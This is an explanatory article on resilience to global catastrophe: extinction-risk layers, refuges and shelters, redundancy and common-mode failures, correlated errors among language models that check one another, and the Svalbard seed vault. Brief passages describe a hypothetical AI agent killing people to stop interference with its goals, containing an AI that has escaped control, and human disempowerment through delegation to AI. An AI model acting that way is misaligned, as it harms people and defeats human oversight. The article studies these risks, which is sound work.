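# Resilience, redundancy and refuges as complements to preventing catastrophe

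## Prevention, response and resilience

A global catastrophe is an event that does grave damage across much of the world. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, sets the threshold at ten million deaths on at least two continents, which is low enough to include a severe pandemic as well as a large nuclear war. Most efforts against such events aim to prevent them. For example, governments negotiate limits on nuclear weapons, and astronomers search for asteroids on course to hit Earth. A smaller number of researchers, engineers and officials plan for the possibility that some of these efforts will fail. They ask who would survive and whether the survivors could rebuild, and they have built or proposed seed vaults, bunkers, island refuges, sealed habitats and settlements in space.

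In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) treat preventing catastrophe and building resilience as parts of one defence with three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response stops a catastrophe from becoming global once it has started. Resilience is humanity's ability to survive a global catastrophe and recover from it. For an engineered virus, laboratory security would be prevention, quarantine would be response, and a self-sufficient community that the virus never reached would add to resilience.

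All three layers provide some protection even without planning. People tend to avoid and discourage activities that hurt them, and they tend to cooperate during disasters. They also live all over the planet, and some are out of contact for months at a time or have several years of food stored. This is why most bad events, even unprecedented ones, carry almost no risk of extinction.

The boundaries between the layers are not sharp, and writers use the terms differently. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count some work done in advance as response, if it limits the damage once a catastrophe has begun. The United Nations disaster office reserves "response" for emergency services during and just after a disaster. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) extends "resilience" to cover infrastructure hardened in advance so that people could still contain an AI system that had escaped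 control.

### The probability of extinction

A risk has to get through all three layers to end the species. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore write its probability of doing so, within some fixed period, as a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. If the catastrophe starts, g is the probability that it becomes global. If it becomes global, e is the probability that humanity dies out.

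Suppose, using invented numbers for an engineered pandemic, that the chance of a serious release this century is 0.2, the chance that a release grows into a global catastrophe is 0.1, and the chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone or leaves survivors who never recover is 0.01. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or one in five thousand. Halving any of the three factors lowers this risk to 0.0001, so better laboratory security that halves the first reduces it as much as shelters that halve the third.

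Absolute changes behave differently. One percentage point off c lowers p by a twentieth, and one point off g lowers it by a tenth. One point off e removes the risk altogether. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that the useful comparison is how many times a given effort could halve each factor, and they add that a factor close to 1 may be very hard to halve even once. A large asteroid is their example. Once it has struck, the catastrophe is almost certain to be global, so money spent on g would do little, whereas deflecting asteroids or securing food production might do a lot. (They also derive advice on splitting a budget between the layers.)

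Halving any of the three factors reduces the chance of extinction equally, but the effects on the chance of a global catastrophe differ. In the pandemic example, that chance is c × g, or 2 per cent. Halving c cuts it to 1 per cent. Halving e leaves it at 2 per cent, so the same number of people are likely to die, although there is a better chance that somebody survives. Anyone who cares about the people alive today, as well as the survival of the species, therefore has a reason to prefer prevention beyond its effect on p.

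The formula also assumes a single risk and layers that do not affect one another. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that travel restrictions in a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, so a stronger response could weaken resilience. Some permanent losses may also happen without a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but never regain any real influence over the course of civilisation. Disempowerment could come about through gradual delegation to AI systems, with no acute disaster for c to measure.

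### How a catastrophe could finish everyone

The factor e depends on how a global catastrophe that kills many people would go on to cause human extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish five ways this could happen, which they call endgames. In three of them, the catastrophe kills everyone directly.

A ubiquity risk is present everywhere that people are or could plausibly be. Examples include a gamma-ray burst that strikes the whole planet and a deadly toxin spread through the atmosphere in large enough amounts. Only people living away from Earth would escape either one.

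A vector risk spreads because people carry it with them. The standard example is a deadly pandemic whose symptoms appear so late that it travels around the world before anyone isolates. To reach everyone, it would still have to get into disaster shelters, submarines and the settlements of isolated peoples.

An agency risk reaches everyone because an intelligent actor, which could be a human group or a machine, is trying to reach everyone. The worked example in *Defence in Depth* is an AI agent that kills people to prevent them from interfering with its objectives. Unlike dust or a virus, an intelligent actor can foresee where people might hide and plan for it.

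The other two endgames are indirect, in that some people survive the catastrophe but the species later dies out. A habitat risk damages the environment until it can no longer support human life, as when dust from an asteroid impact stops crops from growing for many years. A capability risk removes an ability that society needs in the long run. A nuclear war might permanently destroy industrial civilisation and leave the survivors' descendants helpless against a later disaster, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years away, that an advanced society could easily have averted.

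The same weapon or hazard can fall into different classes depending on the scenario. Nuclear war is a habitat risk if smoke and cold starve the survivors, and a capability risk if they live on but never recover. The difference between direct and indirect risks can also be slight. An event that killed 99.9999 per cent of people would formally be indirect, because about eight thousand of today's eight billion would survive, but it would still need some way to reach nearly everyone.

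Shelters help mainly against vector and habitat risks. An isolated, self-sufficient group might never be exposed to a pathogen, and if the sky darkened, it might live on its stored food until the sky cleared.

### When a refuge would matter

A refuge is a place that, by design or by nature, is likely to keep people alive through a global catastrophe so that they can help rebuild. It need not be small or remote. The geographers Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams count China and Western Australia as successful refuges in the first two years of COVID-19, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022). The older debate was about purpose-built shelters, and Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was their most thorough sceptic.

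Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, finds a distinctive case for building a refuge only if three conditions are all met. A global catastrophe must occur, the people in the refuge must survive it, and they must then have some advantage that lets them help civilisation recover when the survivors outside could not have done so alone.

Beckstead went through a list of proposed catastrophes and checked each against the conditions on survival and advantage, without considering how likely the catastrophes were.

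| Kind of catastrophe | Examples | What a refuge would add |
|---|---|---|
| "Overkill" | Alien invasion, runaway AI, self-replicating nanotechnology | Very little, since the people inside would die too |
| Very long environmental damage | Climate change, gamma-ray bursts, supernovae | Little, since the problem would still be there when they came out |
| "Underkill" | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Little, since enough people and goods would remain outside |
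| Intense destruction with a few sole survivors | Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs | A great deal, if the scenario is realistic |
| Global food crisis | Supervolcanoes, asteroid impacts, nuclear winter | Perhaps a food supply out of reach of the fight over what is left |
| Social collapse | An unprecedentedly bad pandemic or world war | Perhaps a group that is already organised |

The best argument for refuges would be that their occupants might be the only survivors of a catastrophe, but Beckstead thinks almost no scenarios fit that description. He cites a 1979 estimate by the US Office of Technology Assessment that an all-out nuclear war would kill 35 to 77 per cent of Americans and 20 to 40 per cent of Russians within thirty days, which would leave many people alive at first. Jebari thinks any nuclear power could feasibly build a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon with a casing that turns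 into long-lived radioactive cobalt. Beckstead found no public record that anyone had built one, and early analysis suggested that the fallout would not spread evenly enough to kill everybody. To leave no survivors outside a refuge, an engineered pandemic would have to reach people who have almost no outside contact. Beckstead concedes a weaker version of the argument, that even if other people survived, those in a refuge might be the only ones able to rebuild an advanced society.

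In a food crisis or a collapse, the stocks in a refuge would be a tiny fraction of what remained in the world's grain stores, farms and warehouses. A refuge could help only by keeping food, tools and skilled people together in one isolated place while survivors elsewhere were scattered or fighting. Beckstead thought this was the most promising use of refuges and deserved more study, but he guessed that ordinary biosecurity and nuclear work, broader stocks of food and skills, or testing ways to scale up food production quickly after a disaster would do more good.

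Special shelters may be useful only within a narrow range of disaster severity. For asteroids, Turchin (2016), in *The map of shelters and refuges from global risks*, estimates that existing shelters would be enough for an impactor under 1 kilometre across, and that no known shelter would help against one of 20 kilometres or more.

Beckstead's survey considered only single catastrophes, because two independent ones are very unlikely to coincide. This is an important gap, since catastrophes need not be independent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues stress that a global catastrophe damages the layers of defence against the next one, so two in quick succession might be fatal even if neither would have been alone. A shelter that seems unnecessary after the first disaster could be needed for the second.

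### The case for refuges

The economist Robin Hanson had made the case earlier, from the statistics of disasters, in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007). He starts from the finding that the severity of many kinds of disaster roughly follows a power law, in which the chance of an event worse than s is k × s^(−α), where k is a constant and a smaller α means a larger share of very big events. When α is below 1, most of the expected harm comes from the biggest events. For deaths in war, Hanson uses a published estimate of α = 0.41.

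No recorded disaster has killed most of humanity, so Hanson had to guess the shape of the curve for disasters that large. If people differ little in their ability to withstand a disaster, everybody dies once its severity reaches the size of the population, and his figures for war then give about a one in a thousand chance of extinction each year. If they differ a lot, because of distance, wealth, health or stored supplies, he uses a formula in which deaths D, severity S and population T satisfy 1/D = 1/S + 1/T. A disaster with S equal to T then kills half the population. Reducing eight billion people to a hundred would take an S about eighty million times T.

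Hanson assumes that humanity would need at least a hundred survivors, living close together, to recover, partly because groups of about seventy seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas. Under the softer formula, the yearly chance of a disaster that leaves fewer than a hundred people is about one in five hundred thousand. Halving the number needed for recovery would lower the risk as much as making such disasters about 25 per cent less frequent.

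Refuges make sense only under the softer formula, because only then does humanity have any real chance of ending up near the borderline, where a few dozen extra survivors could decide the outcome. Awkwardly for the argument, that formula also makes extinction about 500 times less likely than the alternative does, and no data settle which one is right. Beckstead also objects to the power law, at least for earthquakes, because rock breaks before it can store enough energy for a global disaster. The curve must therefore stop before it reaches disasters of that size.

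Hanson proposes a hidden, well-supplied refuge, perhaps deep in a mine, whose occupants would include real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. He reasons that a hundred people could not run an industrial society and would have to retrace their ancestors' path to industry, which he expects to take less than twenty thousand years. Beckstead replies that hunters and farmers would also be among the survivors outside the refuge.

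Jebari applies an engineering approach to extinction events that nobody has foreseen and whose probabilities cannot be calculated. Engineers face a similar problem with complicated systems, so they add barriers that work whatever the cause of failure, such as lifeboats. Jebari proposes an underground shelter with about 150 people inside at all times. They would be drafted much as citizens are for jury duty, spend some weeks in quarantine before going in, and serve for roughly a year. His main departure from Hanson is the permanent staffing, which addresses the vector risk that people who ran to an empty shelter in an emergency could bring in a microbe that had not yet made them ill.

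The shelter would need food for decades, much of it grown indoors, and a small nuclear reactor to light the crops. Jebari gauges the cost by comparison with an Ohio-class submarine, which carries 155 people and which he prices at $2 billion, rather than from an engineering estimate. He allows that a shelter might cost ten times as much. He also disagrees with Hanson about what survivors would need. Earlier generations have used up the coal and oil that were easy to reach, so he would stock solar cells, manufacturing equipment and practical manuals. Hanson thinks the depletion would probably matter little.

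Beckstead accepts that nobody can rule out an unforeseen disaster of the size at which refuges would help. But he argues that most known disasters would be too destructive for refuges, too mild to need them, or would do their harm through hunger and collapse, and that the same is probably true of unknown ones. This is a reasonable default, but it generalises from about fifteen scenarios to ones nobody has thought of.

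Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, are more hopeful, provided that the design is good enough. Their standard of excellence is surface-independence, meaning complete isolation from the Earth's surface, whether underground, under water or in space. This would protect the occupants from the catastrophe and from desperate people afterwards. It is hard to achieve. Stored food takes up space and growing crops can compromise the isolation, so they suggest making food by chemical synthesis, which uses less energy but may be less pleasant to eat. An underground refuge would overheat unless its waste heat could escape into rock, groundwater or ice. Some of the qualities they list also conflict, such as secrecy and accessibility.

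The sharpest disagreement is over Beckstead's condition about advantage, which concerns whether a refuge still matters when plenty of people survive elsewhere. Turchin and Green (2019), in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, relay the argument that it would, because it could pass on culture and give scattered survivors a place to gather. Linch (2022), in *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a refuge could also help with response, since scientists in a secure facility could work on vaccines and treatments while a pandemic was still spreading. Even so, Linch recommends refuges only against "non-agentic" threats, those with no adversary behind them. In August 2022 a group met for a weekend to look into shelters. Vaniver, a participant, later called it a "successful failure" in *Biodefense Shelters*, because the group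 examined the option, found it of low value and mostly stopped putting resources into it.

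## Redundant systems that failed together

The spare barriers that Jebari recommends are a form of redundancy, which means having more than one component that can do the same job. Engineers have long experience of how redundancy goes wrong, but in theory each added component makes total failure much less likely. If a backup generator fails to start one time in a hundred, three such generators that fail independently will all fail together one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001). A fourth would reduce that to one in a hundred million.

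Redundancy depends on components failing independently. Three generators will stop together if they share a contaminated fuel tank or a flooded basement. The failure of several redundant components from one shared cause is called a common-mode failure, though many engineers say "common-cause failure" for much the same thing. The nuclear industry has led work on the subject, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guideline on modelling it to an American reactor safety study of 1975.

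The simplest way to put shared causes into the calculation is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures come from a shared cause that disables every unit, and that the rest happen separately. If each of n units fails with probability q, the probability that all of them fail is

P ≈ ((1 − β)q)^n + βq

The first term is the chance that every unit fails separately, and it shrinks quickly as n grows. The second term is the chance of the shared cause. It does not contain n, so extra units do not reduce it. With q = 0.01, the results are as follows.

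| Number of units | P if failures are independent | P if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.000501 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.000500 |

Although only one failure in twenty has a shared cause, three units fail together about 5 times in 10,000, which is 500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth unit lowers the chance of total failure by less than 0.2 per cent, while halving β, the share of failures with a common cause, would roughly halve it. So beyond two or three units, it usually makes more sense to separate the existing ones better than to buy more.

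The model is crude because a real shared cause may not disable every unit. More detailed models give separate probabilities to two, three or more units failing at once. Engineers also have to estimate β from records of past failures, which are sparse for software and don't exist for catastrophes that have never happened.

### One flood at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake set off a tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, and without outside electricity the plant depended on diesel generators, with batteries as a further backup. The sea came over the protective walls. According to Law in Action's *Unthinkable*, the diesel generator room was closer to sea level than at other Japanese plants. The generators "were drowned," said Pal Vincze of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The water also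 reached some of the batteries.

Reactors 1 to 4 lost all their instrumentation and control systems. One emergency diesel generator, 6B, kept running, and the operators shared its power between units 5 and 6. Elsewhere they worked in darkness with almost no instruments.

The plant had more than one generator, and batteries as a different kind of backup. Neither precaution helped much, because the generators, the battery rooms and the switchgear that distributes the power all lacked protection from a tsunami. An estimate based only on how often diesel engines fail to start would have left out this shared weakness.

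The hazard was partly foreseen. Planners had judged it mainly from historical earthquake records and recent tsunamis, according to GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports. Later estimates of the possible wave height were larger. But TEPCO, the plant's owner, took no interim measures, and the regulator did not require it to act promptly, according to a summary of the IAEA's findings from ICSF, an organisation that supports fishworkers. According to the summary, part of the blame lies with a belief, held in Japan for decades, that the plants' technical design was robust enough.

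### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Physical separation can protect generators from a flood, but it can't protect against a software error, because every copy of a program will make the same error on the same input. Identical copies of a digital mind would share their flaws in the same way. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed a remedy called N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own programs from one specification. The programs run side by side and vote on each answer. If they fail independently, the vote should be far more reliable than any single program.

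By the mid-1980s, some aircraft and railway systems already compared the outputs of two programs to detect mistakes. The Airbus A310 had two programs in the system that controls its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish railway signals near Gothenburg turned red if their two programs gave different results. Such comparisons can't detect a mistake that both programs make.

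*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption statistically. Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Twenty-seven programs passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a carefully checked reference program. They estimated that the million cases corresponded to about twenty years of real use.

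Six of the twenty-seven programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right outputs on more than 99 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic but false in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. The common faults Knight and Leveson had examined all involved programs from both universities, so training at the same university cannot explain them. They suspected that some parts of a problem are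 harder than others, and that people tend to make mistakes in the same parts.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students rejected the experiment. They argued that it had measured only a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In their own later experiment, they removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

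In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that reported failure rates. They found no sign that the last UCLA study had tested for independence. Counting identical faults could not show whether programs failed independently, because different mistakes can cause failures on the same input. They also thought that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. The most telling evidence was that a separate NASA-led study, with twenty programs from four universities, also rejected independence. Its team included John Kelly, one of the critics.

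The critics were right if they meant that voting can still be useful. In Knight and Leveson's own data, the average program failed on 0.0007 of cases, and the average group of three on 0.00004. That is a large improvement, though independent failures would have brought the rate down to about one in a million. Knight and Leveson had objected only to relying on the method for extreme reliability, such as the limit of one failure in a billion hours (more than 100,000 years) that American regulators apply to critical aircraft systems. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such levels.

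### When more guards make a site less safe

People also behave differently when they know there is a backup. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could reduce security, for three reasons. Each new guard might secretly be working with the attackers, and a single insider can undermine the whole force (common-mode error). Each guard may make less effort because others are on watch (social shirking). And people who believe a system has become safer may take greater risks with it (overcompensation).

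Sagan modelled shirking by assuming that one guard working alone is 75 per cent effective and that each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. If the guards' chances of success are independent, two guards protect the site best, with a combined effectiveness of 84 per cent. With six, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero and the site is unprotected.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that this depends heavily on how the loss of effectiveness is calculated. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, protection peaks at about 92 per cent and then declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, protection rises to almost 100 per cent and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Bunn finds multiplication more realistic because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers presumably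 think that six guards provide some protection.

More staff can also reduce the danger from insiders. A site can then require two people to be present wherever one could cause a disaster, and the guards of Russia's nuclear weapons work in threes. One traitor would be a serious problem among five guards facing three attackers, but much less of a problem among twenty. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, so reinforcements might make each of them more effective.

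Bunn adds that hurried expansion can bring dangers such as tired guards on longer shifts and weaker background checks. A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But a simulation cannot show how strong the effects are at a real site, and no public data did so when Bunn wrote. Bunn proposed measuring these effects in the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already hold.

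### Diversity as a remedy

The usual answer to common-mode failure is to make the backups deliberately different. After Fukushima, the IAEA called for defences with "adequate independence, redundancy, diversity and protection", as quoted in *IAEA Fukushima Report*, a summary by the British pro-nuclear group SONE. Knight and Leveson had likewise suggested that programmers stop relying on chance to make their versions differ. Hardware designers look for ways all their components might fail together, then change the design to prevent those failures.

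CrowdStrike sells security software that many organisations install on all their computers. On a Friday in July 2024, it sent out a faulty update that made Windows machines read memory out of bounds, crash and restart in a loop. The update was live for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. A spare computer was useful only if it did not run Windows or had not received the update.

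Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines were affected, under 1 per cent of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage*. The damage was much greater than that share suggests, because CrowdStrike's customers included hospitals and airlines. Recovery took days, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives 29 July as the date by which about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS do not use the faulty file. Those computers kept working, so an organisation that used them alongside Windows would have kept part of its system.

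Superficial differences between programs may not be enough to prevent shared failures, however. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI systems in place of students. They varied the coding tool, the underlying AI model and the programming language, and 48 of 69 attempts passed the acceptance test. In a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Programs in different languages and from different tools often failed on the same inputs. Many of the failing programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

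Voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. Voting did not remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three failed 419 times because two of their members were wrong together. Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider the method useful because AI has made extra versions cheap to produce.

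### AI models that make the same mistakes

The same question matters for AI safety, because developers now use one language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) to check the work of another. If both have the same blind spot, the checker will miss the other's mistake.

Language models share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company had more similar errors. Accurate models also had more similar errors than weak ones, even when different companies had built them.

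The pattern also appears in specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the right answer was sometimes outvoted.

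Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this kind of overlap into an effective number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent.

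Kohli's answer key was the majority view of a hundred people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so part of the models' agreement might come from the questions. But on the items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Choosing one model from each family did not help either.

Averages over pairs of models may understate the problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the strongest models available in mid-2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. Independent errors would almost never produce such a result, and an estimate that accounted for every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3 per cent. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Still, the excess resembles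 the βq term in the beta-factor model, a part of the risk that adding members does not remove.

How much could a more careful choice of partners achieve? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same claims, and counted how often both accepted a false one. If the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both do so is

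p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8 per cent of false claims will get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent, while halving each model's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2 per cent. Improving a checker's accuracy may therefore help more than choosing one whose errors are less correlated with the other's.

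Measurements by Gorbett and colleagues support the same conclusion. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

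They also found a way to catch some shared errors without an answer key, by giving both models two claims that cannot both be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. The check misses the shared error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

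## The Svalbard vaults for seeds and knowledge

Backups are less likely to fail together if they are far apart, and crop scientists have taken this idea further than most. Their genebanks store seeds of crop varieties and their wild relatives for plant breeders who need traits such as resistance to a new disease. The world has about 1,750 genebanks, and many struggle to pay for keeping their seeds alive. In 2008 Norway opened the Svalbard Global Seed Vault to hold spare copies for all of them. It lies inside a mountain on Spitsbergen, an Arctic island about halfway between mainland Norway and the North Pole. A commercial archive in a disused coal mine nearby stores documents and computer code on film.

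The main value of the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, often called a "doomsday vault" in newspapers, is in replacing a single collection that a genebank has lost to war, natural disaster, mismanagement or a change of policy, according to its operators' *Purpose, operations and organisation*. The document also describes a possible role for the vault after a global catastrophe.

### How the seed vault works

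A genebank dries its seeds, seals them in airtight aluminium pouches and packs the pouches in boxes. An average sample contains 500 seeds. At the airport, staff scan the boxes to check that they contain only seeds. NordGen, the Nordic countries' shared genebank, opens the vault three times a year, shelves the boxes and lists their contents in a public database. Storage is free. Nobody works in the vault between openings, but Norway's state property agency, Statsbygg, monitors it from an office in the nearby town of Longyearbyen.

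According to the FAO, the United Nations food agency, the vault takes only seeds that the depositor shares under an international treaty on crop diversity or seeds that come from the depositor's own country. The depositor still owns the seeds, and nobody else may open the boxes or withdraw anything from them. This "black-box" storage lets a country send its seeds abroad without giving up control of them. After a global catastrophe it could be awkward, because the only institution entitled to a box might no longer exist.

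Cooling machines hold the three storage chambers at −18 °C, the international standard for long-term storage. The surrounding permafrost is at −3 to −4 °C, according to the Norwegian government, so if the power failed for good, the seeds would warm up but stay frozen. An experiment in the nearby coal mine gives a partial answer to how long they would live at that temperature. In 1986 Nordic researchers sealed very dry seeds from 16 crops in glass tubes and left them in the permafrost, and they have tested some at intervals since. The table shows their 30-year results, from *Seed Germination after 30 Years Storage in Permafrost*, beside a Dutch comparison of two storage temperatures by van Treuren, Bas and colleagues (2018), from *Rapid loss of seed viability in ex situ conserved wheat and barley*.

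| Seeds | Temperature | Years in storage | Share that germinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, Dutch genebank | −20 °C | 23–33 | 94% (mean) |
| Barley, Dutch genebank | −20 °C | 23–33 | 90% (mean) |
| 38 samples of 16 crops, Svalbard mine | about −3.5 °C | 30 | 80% (median, down from 92%) |
| Barley, Dutch genebank | 4 °C | 23–33 | 75% (mean) |
| Wheat, Dutch genebank | 4 °C | 23–33 | 62% (mean) |

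The wheat and barley at −20 °C had lost none of their viability. In the mine, most of the decline came after the first twenty to twenty-five years. Rye, wheat and English ryegrass did worst, and the samples that were moistest when stored had the lowest germination. A vault without power would therefore probably protect most crops for a few decades, but some important cereals would be failing by then.

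With the cooling on, the best seeds should last much longer. NordGen's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the lifetime of well-dried seeds of the hardiest species at centuries, though nobody has stored seeds under modern conditions for long enough to confirm this. Lettuce, onion and pepper are short-lived, according to the review *Long-Term Storage and Longevity of Orthodox Seeds*, while barley and maize last well. Even within one crop, wheat, a study of seeds stored at −15 °C for 34 years found that germination ranged from 0 to 87 per cent across samples. Carrot seed declined markedly in China's national genebank, yet carrot seed in the Svalbard mine had kept more than 95 per cent of its original germination after 35 years, NordGen reported. The conditions in which a seed grew and dried seem to matter about as much as its species.

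The depositing genebank therefore has to check the seeds. It keeps seeds from the same lot at home under similar conditions, tests those, and sends a fresh sample to Svalbard when germination drops. The weakness is that the vault depends on the genebanks it backs up. If a genebank is destroyed, its seeds in Svalbard keep ageing, and nobody is testing seeds from the same lot.

By June 2026 the vault held 1,401,285 samples, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). In October, 21 genebanks added more than 16,000, including 773 from Ukraine, as Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) reported. This brought the total to about 1.42 million samples from more than 130 genebanks, a little under a third of the vault's capacity of 4.5 million. Norway spent about €8.3 million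 building the vault, which costs about €1 million a year to run.

Some important foods are missing from the seed vault. Coffee, cocoa, coconut and mango seeds die when dried and frozen. Bananas and potatoes produce seeds rarely or not at all, so genebanks have to preserve them in other ways. European and Norwegian law also keeps out genetically modified seeds.

### Replacing the Aleppo collection

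The vault's one large test so far involved the genebank that the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept at Tel Hadia, 33 kilometres south of Aleppo in Syria. The genebank held 141,052 samples, including thousands of traditional varieties and wild relatives of wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas from the Fertile Crescent, where farming began. Some of these plants have probably disappeared from the fields.

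ICARDA was among the vault's first depositors and had sent more than 100,000 samples by the time war broke out in March 2011. Its staff kept working through the fighting and sent another 14,363 in three shipments, the last in January 2014. They did not tell the press about the shipments until that April. Svalbard then held 116,476 samples, or 83 per cent of the collection, and ICARDA sent Turkey nearly 14,000 samples that had no other duplicate. The last staff left Tel Hadia later that year. At least two armed groups have occupied the site since, and long power cuts have probably damaged any seeds that remain.

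In September 2015 ICARDA asked for its seeds back. It withdrew them in batches for new genebanks in Lebanon and Morocco: 38,071 samples in 2015, 54,356 in 2017 and the last 24,049 in 2019, according to ICARDA. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* reports that all the seeds from the first two batches germinated well.

Getting the boxes back was easier than rebuilding the collection from them. Each sample is large enough to preserve a variety but far too small to distribute, so ICARDA had to grow it and harvest new seed. It has processed more than 30,000 samples a year since 2016. Cereals are fairly simple to multiply in bulk, but plants that cross-pollinate need separate cages to stop varieties from mixing. The station in Lebanon has 200 of these cages, where bumblebees pollinate the plants. By September 2020 ICARDA had returned 81,007 fresh samples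 to Svalbard, though rebuilding the whole collection was expected to take until 2030 or later.

A sample of 500 wheat seeds weighs about 20 grams, and a farmer sows well over 100 kilograms on a hectare. If each seed yielded thirty, the sample would become 600 grams after one harvest, 18 kilograms after two and 540 kilograms after three, enough to sow about four hectares. The vault therefore could not feed anyone in the first years after a catastrophe, and survivors would have to plant whatever they found in barns and warehouses. The vault would become useful later if those varieties did badly in a changed climate or caught a disease that an older variety could resist.

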